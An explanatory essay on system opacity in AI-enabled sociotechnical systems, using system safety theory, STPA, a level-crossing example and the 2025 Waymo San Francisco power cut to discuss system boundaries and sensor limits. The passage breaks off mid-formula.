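# Opacity of AI-enabled sociotechnical systems: system boundaries, sensor limits and data scope

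## Why a system with AI in it can be hard to understand as a whole

A sociotechnical system is a group of people, organisations, rules and machines that together produce an outcome none of them produces alone. Examples include power grids, railways, hospitals and fleets of driverless taxis. Many of these systems now contain learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than rules written by a programmer. Researchers call a model opaque when people cannot find out why it gives a particular output, and much of their work concerns the model alone. But an operator who knows a model in every detail may still be unable to predict what the system around it will do next, because that also depends on sensors, other companies' data and people the operator does not employ.

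Definitions of a sociotechnical system vary somewhat in emphasis. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, define it by the mutual dependence of its social and technical elements, which include work processes and the external environment. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, lists technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. Under either definition, the developer of a model supplies one part of the system.

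### Hazards and accidents on a stretch of road

Safety engineering distinguishes accidents from hazards, and a stretch of town road can illustrate the difference. The road passes a set of traffic lights, crosses a railway at a level crossing, and then reaches a second set of lights. There is room for 12 cars between the rails and the second lights. An accident is an event that causes a loss, in this case a train hitting a car. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions of the environment. Cars standing on the rails are a hazard, although nobody is harmed until a train arrives.

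Dobbe takes his definition of a hazard from *Engineering a Safer World* by Nancy Leveson (2011), a pioneer of system safety. The definition is useful in practice because it focuses on what engineers can change. The town does not run the trains and cannot keep them away, but it has some control over whether cars stand on the rails, so its engineers can work to remove that hazard.

A queue that reaches the rails is an emergent property of the road. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a property that has a compact description at the level of the whole and an unwieldy one at the level of the parts. "The queue is 15 cars long" describes the whole, but deriving that fact from the parts would require the timing of both sets of lights, the arrival of every car and the habits of every driver. A person on a footbridge could count the cars, but an inspector who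 examined the lamps, the cars and the timing plans one at a time would not find the queue. Safety engineers hold that safety is emergent in the same sense. It makes little sense to ask whether a set of traffic lights is safe without saying which road it stands on.

### Opaque to whom, and for what purpose

Much of the later philosophical work on opacity starts from Paul Humphreys's definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, meaning those that bear on what X can know or justify about it. The same process may therefore be opaque to one person and clear to another, and its opacity to one person may change over time. Humphreys adds a stronger notion, essential opacity, for cases in which X could never know all of those elements, given X's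 nature. He was writing about scientific simulations, whose computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow.

Humphreys says little about what makes an element relevant. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, ties relevance to a person's role and the questions that come with it. His example is a program that estimates the risk of a loan. A bank teller needs to know what to type in and which output to pass on to the back office, while the engineer who maintains the program needs to know about the internal variables that turn inputs into outputs. A list of those variables would not help the teller. Opacity is thus relative to a purpose as well as to a person, and the question of whether a system is opaque can't be answered without specifying both.

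Burrell (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or state knows how its algorithm works but does not disclose it. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, describes a closely related case as "shallow" opacity, as when a bank could find out why its system refused a credit card but tells the applicant only that the system has decided. The second is lack of skill, since most people cannot read code. The third is the scale and workings of learned models, which even experts may be unable to understand. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that a person able to understand a model in principle may give up in practice because it has so many connections, and that developers who retrain a model every few weeks or months may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it.

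The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Disclosure removes secrecy but doesn't help readers who lack the skill to use what the company discloses, though training or expert help can. For the opacity of large models, researchers have developed "explainable AI" techniques, which are meant to identify the features of an input or the internal representations that account for an output. Zednik expects these techniques to reduce the problem but not necessarily eliminate it. All of these remedies focus on the model.

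### A controller that anyone can read

Suppose the town controls the traffic lights before the railway with a very simple model. Every 90 seconds, the controller reads the average speed of traffic on the road ahead and sets the green time from a three-row table. One car passes for every two seconds of green.

| Average speed on the road ahead | Green time | Cars entering per cycle |
|---|---|---|
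| Above 30 km/h | 40 seconds | 20 |
| 15 to 30 km/h | 24 seconds | 12 |
| Below 15 km/h | 10 seconds | 5 |

Any resident can read this. It doesn't matter whether an engineer wrote the rows or an algorithm learned them from past traffic, because there is nothing else to read.

A company computes the speed figure from the movements of drivers' phones. When too few phones send data, the company uses the usual speed for that hour instead, as its contract with the town allows. The second set of lights, beyond the railway, belongs to the county and lets 20 cars out in each cycle.

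Now a phone maker tightens a privacy setting. Few phones on this road still report, and the company's figure for the evening rush settles at the usual 38 km/h. The controller gives 40 seconds of green, 20 cars enter, 20 leave and nobody notices anything. Some weeks later the county shortens the green at its own lights to help a bus route, so only 15 cars leave per cycle. This change would also have been harmless if the phones had still been reporting, because the growing queue would have brought the speed below 15 km/h and the controller would have admitted five cars at a time until the road cleared. With so few phones reporting, the figure stays at 38 km/h. Five cars remain after the first cycle, ten after the second and 15 after the third, which is three more than there is room for. Unless drivers hold back on their own, there are cars on the rails within four and a half minutes.

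The table is correct, the company has kept to its contract and the county has a faster bus. An engineer who asks why the green light lasted 40 seconds is told that the speed figure was above 30 km/h, which is a complete answer but doesn't help her. She needs to know the company's rule for filling gaps, the phone maker's new setting and the county's new timing plan, and three different organisations hold those facts.

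Her difficulty is system opacity, which means that a given person or body cannot learn what they need to know about a whole system. It does not involve model opacity, which means that a single model within the system is hard to understand. Humphreys observed that when scientists divide a task among groups, no one person understands all of it, and he distinguished this from the opacity that comes from computation. System opacity results largely from this division of work. Secrecy and lack of skill can make it worse, since the company may treat its gap-filling rule as a trade secret and the town's staff may not know to ask about it. It can also persist when everyone is open and competent, because nobody has had a reason to put the facts together.

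A system can also become easier to understand even when the model inside it becomes more opaque. The town could, for example, replace the table with a neural network that no one can interpret, and also install a detector that turns the first lights red whenever the queue comes within four car lengths of the rails. The engineer would then understand the model less, but she may well understand the system better for the purpose of keeping cars off the rails.

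Data from a supplier has caused real interruptions. Kroll and colleagues cite a popular security program whose maker sent out improperly formatted scanning data. Computers around the world stopped and needed a restart, and transport networks and financial markets broke down with them. The bad data was a plain fault, but users of those transport networks had little reason to think that their journey depended on a security program's data.

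### Why good components do not add up to a safe system

Leveson's central argument, which Kroll and colleagues carry over to AI, has five steps:

1. A test of a component shows how it behaves under the conditions that its specification assumes.
2. An accident arises from a hazard, and a hazard is a state of the whole system.
3. Whether the system can reach that state depends on how its components interact (people and organisations included) as well as on how each of them behaves.
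4. The specifications of the components do not, between them, cover every interaction that can occur in use.
5. Every component can therefore pass its tests while the system can still reach a hazard.

A model described by Kroll and colleagues illustrates the problem with testing. American health care providers used it to pick out high-risk patients for extra care. The model used the cost of a patient's past care to estimate how severe the illness was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A test that compared its predictions with actual costs could still have given very good results. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws on an admission in the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by 96 experts, that technical tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from those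 in the real world.

Kroll and colleagues' strongest example of interactions is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was evidence enough. The airliner's version differed in ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. Regulators could learn little about the subsystem in the airliner from its record in the tanker. The Chernobyl example is less convincing. Kroll and colleagues write that investigators found no specific component failure, but elsewhere in the same article they mention design flaws that the Soviet nuclear industry ignored. A component with a flawed design can work as its designers intended, but that is a different problem from sound components interacting badly.

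This conclusion depends mostly on the claim that specifications leave some interactions out. It is much weaker for a small, closed system, where an engineer may be able to list and check every interaction. Software engineers can also prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Such a proof could show that the town's controller always gives 10 seconds of green when its speed figure is below 15 km/h, but not that the figure describes the traffic. The more outside suppliers, neighbours and members of the public a system involves, the harder it is to believe that anyone has a complete list of its interactions.

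Leveson also holds that high reliability is not *necessary* for safety. A signal that fails every month, but always turns red when it does, may annoy drivers without endangering them. Kroll and colleagues summarise similar findings from research on what safety scholars call high-reliability organisations. Some organisations keep a strong safety record with unreliable equipment because their staff know its limits and work around them.

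### Complexity and coupling

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow proposed two properties that identify the systems in which unforeseen interactions do the most damage. He developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways the people in charge neither expect nor see at once. The summary of *Normal Accidents* on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, gives a workable test, which is that no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of a given action. Perrow contrasts such systems with linear ones, which have traits such as dedicated connections, few feedback loops and direct information about what is going on. The road to the railway has none of these traits. Its speed figure is indirect information, the phone data also serve other customers, and the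 lights and traffic affect each other in a feedback loop.

In a tightly coupled process, the next step cannot wait, the order of steps is fixed, there is only one way to reach the goal, and the only buffers are those designed in advance. In the road example, the buffer is space for 12 cars, and a surplus of five cars per cycle fills it before anyone in the town hall is likely to look. Mistakes in a complex system are easier to correct when it is not tightly coupled. According to AHRQ PSNet, many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled. In the others, there is usually time to notice a mistake and put it right.

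Where both properties are present, Perrow considered a major accident almost inevitable. He also distrusted the usual response of adding warnings and safeguards, because each addition makes the system more complex and may make a new kind of accident possible. At Chernobyl, for example, operators were testing a new safety system when the disaster began. Perrow's diagnosis is more persuasive than his fatalism, because engineers who can't foresee every path to a hazard can sometimes remove the hazard itself, which Kroll and colleagues consider better. A bridge over the railway would keep cars off the rails whatever the phone maker, the company and the county did next. However, it would cost far more than a three-row table, and towns have level crossings because of that expense.

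Adding AI to a system tends to make it both more interactively complex and more tightly coupled, in Perrow's terms. A learned model usually draws on more sources of data than the device it replaces, and automatic decisions leave less time for a person to step in.

### The case for simply building a better model

An engineer might accept that good components don't guarantee a safe system, but object that this doesn't establish how often interactions cause harm. If most harm comes from models that misinterpret their inputs, it makes sense to improve the models first and study the social side later.

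Improving individual components can do a lot to make a system safer. Kroll and colleagues call component performance necessary. In May 2016, a Tesla running on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Dobbe quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board's finding that the car's automation was not designed to identify the lorry and could not do so. A better vision system might have saved the driver's life. In an invented example, a fleet has 100 losses a year, 80 caused by model errors and 20 by interactions. A model with a tenth of the errors would reduce the total to 28, and few management reforms could be expected to achieve as much.

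The objection weakens as the model improves. With the same figures, a further tenfold improvement prevents only about seven more losses, and interactions then account for nearly all the losses that remain. The split between 80 and 20 also cannot be worked out from the model's test results. It has to come from records of what went wrong in the whole system, so the claim that the model is the main problem already depends on some knowledge of the rest of the system.

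The objection also assumes that the 20 stay at 20 as the model improves, but people may pay less attention when the model is better. Flehmig and colleagues give complacency as an example of emergence: a highly reliable AI system and undertrained operators can together produce complacency that neither would produce alone. At Williston, the Safety Board found that the automation had limits and that its design let the driver disengage from the road for long periods. Better vision would not have changed that design, and might have encouraged the driver to disengage more. The size of this effect varies between systems, and it does not necessarily cancel the gain from a better model.

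On the road to the railway, a better model could help only if it first had better information, for instance from a camera at the crossing. To think of adding the camera, the town would have to know that the county's lights matter, that none of its own sensors monitors the rails, and that the speed figure no longer describes the traffic. Each of these gaps corresponds to a question that an operator can ask of any such system. The first is what belongs to the system, which is a question about its system boundary. Engineers often work out this boundary with the help of a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The second is what the system can detect, which is a question of observability, or whether someone can work out the state that matters from the available measurements. The third is what its data covers. This is the data scope, meaning the situations, places, times and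 people that the data represents. The scope of the speed figure had included the cars on this road that same evening, until the phone maker's update replaced them with an average of earlier evenings.

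## Drawing the boundary of the system

A system boundary is the line an analyst draws between the system and what she treats as its environment. The equipment does not determine where the boundary goes. The town with the level crossing could draw it around the traffic-light controller, around the whole road, or around the road together with the phone-data company and the county, and its engineers would look for different hazards in each case. They would also tend to assume that everything outside the boundary will keep working as usual. A power cut in San Francisco in 2025 showed how much can depend on that assumption.

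### The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025

Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It had about 1,000 of them in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). When a car is unsure how to proceed, it sends a question to a person in a remote operations centre, who suggests an action but does not drive the car. The car normally carries on once it has an answer. This arrangement is known as remote assistance.

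On 20 December a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city by Fortune's count. Traffic lights failed over a wide area. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car first sent an assistant a request to confirm its choice. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of them stood in the road waiting for an answer. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment. They had worked in smaller outages, but the company had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

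*Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026) gives a timeline of the evening. At 4 p.m. Waymo told a newspaper that its cars were still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted the company's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., apparently without immediately telling the mayor.

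The county's transportation authority (SFCTA) later held a hearing. Its *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. The figure of 1,500 is larger than the fleet, so it probably counts stops rather than cars. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of *Fast Company*'s review of city documents, gives nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, which would fit that reading. It also mentions 31 calls to Waymo from emergency dispatchers.

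The reason the cars waited so long is less certain. Experts who spoke to Axios suspected that the phone network had failed along with the lights. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered that possibility and two others in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, and called all three speculation. The other two were that the assistants could reach the cars but had no suggestion the cars would accept, and that the company lacked a good way to sort and assign requests when there were more than its staff could handle. Waymo later mentioned a backlog, which suggests that many requests did get through, though the phone network may still have failed on some streets.

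California's two robotaxi regulators, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), both said they were looking into the incident, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). At a CPUC conference in January, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The CPUC also asked companies and public bodies how the stoppages had affected police, fire and other emergency services, and San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2026), filed comments on the question.

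Two later decisions concern matters other than the power cut. In August 2026, the CPUC approved an updated passenger safety plan in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Waymo had submitted the plan because it was adding new territory and a new vehicle. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways after incidents in construction zones.

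### Five steps for drawing the line

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of finding hazards that Leveson and John Thomas set out in a handbook in 2018. Engineers have used it in space flight, nuclear power and aviation. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapt it to learned models and describe its four stages. Analysts name the losses, the boundary and the hazards, then draw a control structure, then list the commands that would be unsafe, and finally work out what could lead to such a command. The opening two stages do most of the work of setting a boundary. An operator can extend them into a procedure of five steps:

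1. Name the losses that the analysis should help to prevent.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. Sort each element into what the operator controls, what it depends on, and the environment.
4. Record who made each choice and why.
5. Ask of each element: what if this fails everywhere at once?

A loss in STPA is harm to anything that a stakeholder values, so the list can include wasted time or a damaged reputation as well as deaths. Rismani and her co-authors recommend listing four to six losses, and never more than ten. The choice of losses strongly affects the rest of the analysis. If a robotaxi company lists only collisions, a car standing still at a junction looks like a success because it hits nobody. If the company also lists late ambulances, a driverless car that nobody can move out of a traffic lane becomes a hazard.

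In the diagram of the control structure, each controller, which may be a person, an organisation or an algorithm, stands above the process it controls. Arrows pointing down stand for commands, and arrows pointing up stand for feedback. Analysts also note how each controller makes its decisions and what it believes about the process below it, since a controller with a false belief can give a harmful command in good faith. For a robotaxi fleet, a simple version might have these entries:

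| Controller | What it controls | Command | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| State regulators | The company | Permits and conditions | Reports and hearings |
| Company managers | The fleet | Run or pause the service | Number and location of stopped cars |
| Remote assistants | A car that has asked for help | Suggested action | The car's question and its position |
| Driving software | The car's steering and brakes | Turn, speed up, stop | Sensor readings |

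Gaps in the diagram can be as informative as the entries. The city's emergency managers are missing from it because they had no direct way to command the fleet or learn its state. That is why the mayor was texting a chief executive. The mayor told reporters afterwards that the city needed a direct line to Waymo during such events.

The later stages of STPA also build on the diagram. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, does harm when given, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or ends too soon. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. In STPA's terms, he was describing a correct command that came too late.

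The next step is to sort the elements into three groups. The company controls its driving software, the number of assistants on duty, the rule for when a car requests help, and the decision to pause. Pedestrians, the weather and other drivers belong to the environment. The phone network and the electricity supply to the traffic lights are dependencies, meaning things outside the operator's control that the system needs in order to behave as described. Without this third group, an analyst would probably group the phone network with the weather and then forget that the cars rely on it. Listing it as a dependency gives her a place to record what the system needs from the network, who supplies it, and how anyone would know that it had failed.

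This boundary is wider than some users of STPA would draw. Rismani and colleagues define the boundary by control, and compare it to a company repairing a roof, which can put up fences on that roof but not on the neighbour's. Defining the boundary this way helps in deciding who should install a safeguard. It works less well for deciding what to examine, because a system can depend on things its operator doesn't control.

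The written record is needed because competent people will disagree. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, expect different analysts with the same sources to produce different control structures and different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which open judgements to inspection but do not remove them. A useful entry gives the element, its category, the person who decided, the date and the reason. For example, the one-line entry "Phone network: dependency; operations manager, 3 March; two carriers, never tested with both down" shows a successor what to check. The record can later supply the context statement of a safety case, and the diagram gives accident investigators a starting point.

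The final question is the easiest to skip. Companies often plan for a component to fail occasionally in one place, and their experience of such failures can mislead them about a failure that happens everywhere. Waymo's confirmations, for example, had worked during smaller outages. The question also applies to separations that an operator takes for granted. In 2026, AI developers found that tests they had thought were isolated had reached real organisations.

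### One car, or the fleet and what it depends on

An analyst could draw the boundary for Waymo's service around a single car, or around the fleet together with the remote assistants, the phone network and the power grid. A power cut that darkens a traffic signal is an external event in the first analysis and a failure within the system in the second.

| | One car | Fleet, assistants, phone network and grid |
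|---|---|---|
| The dark signal | One unusual junction | Part of a failure across a third of the city |
| Help from an assistant | Available after a short wait | A limited supply that all the cars share |
| Stopping when in doubt | The cautious choice | Cautious for a few cars, harmful for hundreds |
| Main hazard in view | The car enters the junction at the wrong moment | Standing cars block emergency vehicles |
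| Likely remedies | Better handling of dark signals | Fewer requests, more assistants, an earlier pause, a direct line to the city |

In an invented example, a fleet of 800 cars makes 400 requests for help in an ordinary hour. Each of the company's 40 assistants needs 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 4,800 an hour. The requests use about 8% of that capacity. A manager who saw that percentage might reasonably wonder whether the company employs too many assistants.

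Then the power fails across the city. Each car meets 20 dark signals an hour and asks for confirmation at one in three:

800 cars × 20 signals × 1/3 = 5,333 requests an hour

Requests are arriving at 111% of the rate the assistants can handle, so the backlog starts to grow by 533 requests an hour. Every car is following its instructions, and every assistant is working as fast as before. A test of one car would have found nothing wrong, because that car would have had its answer in 30 seconds.

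The backlog levels off because a waiting car meets no more signals. This happens when 720 cars are still moving and together make 4,800 requests an hour. At any given moment, the other 80 are standing at junctions, for about a minute each. These waits would annoy other drivers but would hardly paralyse a city.

Small changes make it much worse. If the junctions are so jammed and confusing that an assistant needs 60 seconds for each answer, capacity drops to 2,400 requests an hour. The fleet then settles with only 360 cars moving and 440 standing, each for an average of 11 minutes. If the phone network fails as well, no answers arrive. A car that meets ten signals in half an hour has less than a 2% chance of passing them all without needing an answer, so about 14 of the 800 cars would still be moving by then.

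In this example, if the cars requested help at only one dark signal in ten, they would make 1,600 requests an hour, a third of the original capacity. Waymo took a similar approach when it began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. This shortens the queue but removes some of the checks it had introduced to catch mistakes, so the cars' own decisions have to be good enough without them. Doubling the number of assistants to 80 would also work if each answer still took 30 seconds, but at 60 seconds they would be as overloaded as the original 40.

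The order in which assistants answer requests also affects delays. Smith noticed in the pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who takes requests in order of arrival may spend time on a car that cannot move until the one in front of it gets an answer. Smith suspects that this is hard to fix for a company that treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system. He warns that a poorly managed queue can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would.

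Koopman drew a similar conclusion, telling Fortune that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He was more worried about an earthquake, which could stop thousands of cars while ambulances and fire engines needed the roads. He thinks a regulator that has watched a company mishandle a power cut should demand proof that the company can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote operations, including backup for a catastrophic failure.

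Waymo stressed the scale of the outage and blamed the city-wide gridlock mainly on the number of dead traffic lights. This is partly right, since other public transport also had to cut services that day, and traffic in San Francisco would have been bad without any robotaxis. But the size of the outage explains the traffic better than it explains the queue. Smith calls the conditions unusual but foreseeable, and Cummings points out that California loses power all the time. An operator that had considered all the signals failing at once could have done the arithmetic above with its own figures.

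### How analysts chose boundaries in three medical and creative systems

Rismani and colleagues had to choose boundaries for three systems in medicine and the arts. The first is a model under development in the Netherlands that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a dangerous infection. The second is a Canadian project in which a learning algorithm adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes. The third is the use of image generators by artists who prepare storyboards for videos.

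Three criteria have been proposed for placing a system's boundary. The boundary should include the parts that the system's designers have some control over, reflect how much information the analyst has about each part, and suit the purpose of the analysis, which may come from a regulation or a policy.

In each case they drew three boundaries, none of them around the model alone. For the sepsis warning, one enclosed data collection and processing, one the model's development and evaluation, and one its use in the hospital. A boundary around the model alone would have been of little use, because the people they consulted had little insight into what a model had learned and little control over it. Those people did control the choice of data, the tests and how others used the output.

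The insulin project needed a separate boundary for daily operation, because the algorithm then sets the dose without a person's approval. For the image generators, "use of the demo" was too vague, since people can use such a tool for almost anything. The analysts narrowed it to making and publishing one product, such as a storyboard. In that process, an artist can still change the prompt, apply a filter or decide not to publish.

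Drawing the boundary around the hospital shows how a management decision can alter the control structure without changing the equipment. The alarm is feedback to doctors if they are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the warning system in effect controls them. For that case, the analysts moved the warning system above the doctors in the diagram.

The criteria of control and information tend to exclude the parts that the analyst understands least, which is a weakness when the concern is system opacity. Waymo does not control the phone network and may know little about its backup power, so both criteria would favour leaving the network out. The resulting diagram would omit one of the most likely reasons for a whole fleet to stop. A list of dependencies partly corrects this, because an analyst can record that the system needs the network without knowing how the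 network works.

In the sepsis case, the analysts similarly left clinicians out of the data-collection diagram, yet one problem they identified there was that the data team might fail to consult physicians. They could identify it only because they already knew that physicians mattered. They also left nurses and parents out of the hospital diagram "for simplicity", though they expected both to be involved. A first draft has to leave something out, and the analysts were open about what they had omitted. But the diagram doesn't show that a nurse who notices a baby looks unwell could contradict a silent alarm.

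### Whose harm counts

The analysts list the baby's parents as stakeholders but leave them out of the diagram. The philosopher and social scientist Werner Ulrich describes people in this position as "affected but not involved". In the 1980s he developed a set of questions for examining where people draw boundaries, a practice he calls boundary critique. Ulrich (2022), in *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*, argues that every boundary is partial, both because it takes in only part of the situation and because it serves some people better than others.

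The twelve questions cover motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy, with three on each. Ulrich recommends asking each question twice, once about how things are and once about how they ought to be. The table below applies four of them to the San Francisco power cut. Its right-hand column gives one of several possible views.

| Topic and question | How things were | How they might have been |
|---|---|---|
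| Motivation: what counts as success? | Safe, completed trips | Safe trips, and no delay to emergency services |
| Power: who decides when to pause the fleet? | Waymo | Waymo, or the city in a declared emergency |
| Knowledge: whose experience counts? | Mainly that of the company's engineers | Also that of fire crews and dispatchers |
| Legitimacy: who speaks for people affected but not involved? | The mayor, by text message | A city official with a direct line to the company |

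Where the two answers differ, people have not yet settled where the boundary lies. The row on knowledge may be the clearest example. According to Fortune, the city's transport and fire chiefs had reported dozens of cases of robotaxis stopping and blocking traffic before the CPUC approved commercial service in August 2023. Organisations with little say over the fleet therefore had the relevant experience more than two years before the power cut. Smith describes local officials as often among the best informed and least powerful people in the field.

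Ulrich thinks that no method, including his own questions, can identify the correct boundary. People who disagree about a boundary often disagree about values, and they cannot work out from more data on the phone network how many minutes of an ambulance's time a taxi service is worth. He considers this a question of legitimacy, which democratic institutions have to decide. His questions help by making the choice explicit. An engineer who leaves ambulances out of the analysis has made a judgement about whose harm counts, even if she only meant to simplify the diagram.

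A master's student who tried the questions in interviews told Ulrich that people liked the idea but found the wording long and inaccessible. Ulrich replied that each question has a short form, which most people can use once they understand the intent. For an operator with little time, the question about people who are affected but not involved is probably the best one to start with, since answering it can add a loss to the list in a few minutes.

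### When to stop

The obvious objection to a wide boundary is that it could be extended forever. The cars need the phone network, the phone network needs electricity, the substation needs maintenance crews, and the crews need roads. Involving more people creates a similar problem. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a dilemma between including enough perspectives to reach a legitimate agreement and setting requirements that someone can carry out.

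Carlucci and colleagues studied the risk that an AI company loses control of AI agents that write code inside the company, and they set a fairly narrow system boundary at the edge of the organisation. They acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes, because the worst outcomes would harm society as a whole. But they argue that mixing losses to the company with losses to society would make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements that anyone could act on.

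Time is a serious constraint in practice. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The practitioners heard about STPA and an older method that examines components one by one, and gave their first reactions. The interviews suggested that such methods could give their work a useful structure but would be difficult to fit into such a fast-moving industry. Eight earlier interviews by Martelaro and colleagues had also pointed to the fast pace, along with a lack of incentives for teams and a tendency to underestimate the effort. In their later guide to STPA, Rismani and colleagues noted that practitioners particularly liked starting from harms and being able to map a complicated system.

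These reactions support starting with a small first draft. The guide recommends beginning with three or four controllers and processes, four or five commands, and two to six hazards, then refining the diagram later. A team could do that in an afternoon, but it would still need a way to decide which dependencies to follow further.

A workable rule is to follow a dependency outward until knowing more about it would no longer change what the operator does. Waymo, for example, needs a plan for losing traffic lights across a large part of the city. The plan is the same whether a fire, a storm or a maintenance error caused the loss, so the company's analysts can list the grid as a dependency without studying how substations are maintained.

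Analysts should first check whether two dependencies share a supply. Traffic lights and phone masts, for example, both run on electricity. If cars are meant to phone an assistant when the lights go out, a power cut could disable the lights and the phones in the same minute. To discover this, an analyst has to look one step past the phone network, at its power source and how long its batteries last. What she finds could well change the plan, for example by having cars park after a few minutes without contact. Once she knows this, further details about the network are unlikely to matter.

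Under this rule, the right boundary depends on who draws it, because different organizations can take different actions. A city can install batteries at its main junctions, so its analysts have a reason to find out which lights share a substation. A regulator can make a permit conditional on an emergency drill. The rule applies only to causes, so an operator with no reason to investigate the substation still has good reason to keep the delayed ambulance on its list of losses.

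## Finding out what the sensors cannot show

The town with the level crossing now knows that its road depends on a phone-data company and on the county's lights. It has not yet asked whether anyone in the town hall could tell if cars were standing on the rails. After drawing the system boundary, an operator still has to find out which states of the system its sensors register, which ones people only infer, and which ones could change without affecting any reading.

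### From hazards to measurements

An operator can work through this in four steps:

1. List the states that matter for each hazard.
2. Name the measurement that reveals each state.
3. Mark every state that people only infer from something else.
4. Check each measurement for range, blind areas, resolution, delay, calibration and shared sources.

For the hazard of cars on the rails, the first three steps might produce this table:

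| State that matters | Measurement the town has | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cars standing on the rails | None | Inferred from the speed figure |
| Length of the queue at the second lights | None | Inferred from the speed figure |
| Speed of traffic now | Phone movements | Measured if enough phones report, otherwise a past average |
| Cars leaving at the second lights | None | Inferred from the county's old timing plan |
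| A train approaching | None (the railway has its own) | Unknown to the town |

The top three rows all depend on the speed figure, so the town loses all three when the phones stop reporting. People easily overlook this because a number on a screen looks like a measurement even when it is an average of earlier evenings.

The fourth step matters even when a sensor works properly. A camera at the town's crossing may have a range of 80 metres on a clear day and 30 in fog, and a lorry at the front of the queue creates a blind area behind it. Resolution is the smallest difference that a measurement can register. A phone position that may be off by ten metres cannot show whether a car is on the rails or just past them. Delay matters more when the state changes quickly. The town's controller reads the speed figure only once per cycle, and between readings more cars can enter than there is room for.

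Calibration is the match between a reading and a trusted reference. If a passing lorry knocks the pole, the camera loses calibration, and the part of the picture that the software treats as the rails shows the pavement instead. The camera may also share a power supply with the traffic lights.

### Where the information gets lost

When a system fails to respond to something in front of it, an outside observer cannot tell whether the sensor did not register it, the model misread it, or the software discarded it.

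Changing the model cannot recover information that the sensor never received. Fog can scatter light before it reaches a camera, and in 2023 a pedestrian lay outside the view of a Cruise robotaxi's lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes weak or ambiguous sensor signals from mistakes made by the learned model that interprets them. Some of those mistakes come from gaps in the training data, and others from misleading patterns in it. For example, one model for telling bears from dogs relied on the snow in the background.

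Software can discard information that it already has. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but kept changing how it classified her. With each new classification it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Even with the misclassifications, a rule that preserved her movement history might have given the car time to brake.

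To tell these failures apart, an investigator needs recordings of the raw sensor data, the model's interpretation, and the information that the planning software used. If a person can find the pedestrian in the raw data but not in the model's output, the error was in the model's interpretation. If she appears in the model's output but the planned path runs through her, the planning software discarded the detection. A company that stores only the final decisions cannot make these comparisons, and may buy a better camera when the fault was in the planning software's rules.

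### Working out a state from its measurements

A state can be observable, meaning that someone can work it out from the available measurements, without having a sensor of its own. If two pipes join into a third, for example, a water company that measures the joint flow and one of the others can find the missing flow by subtraction. Engineers write the general relation as

z = Hx + e

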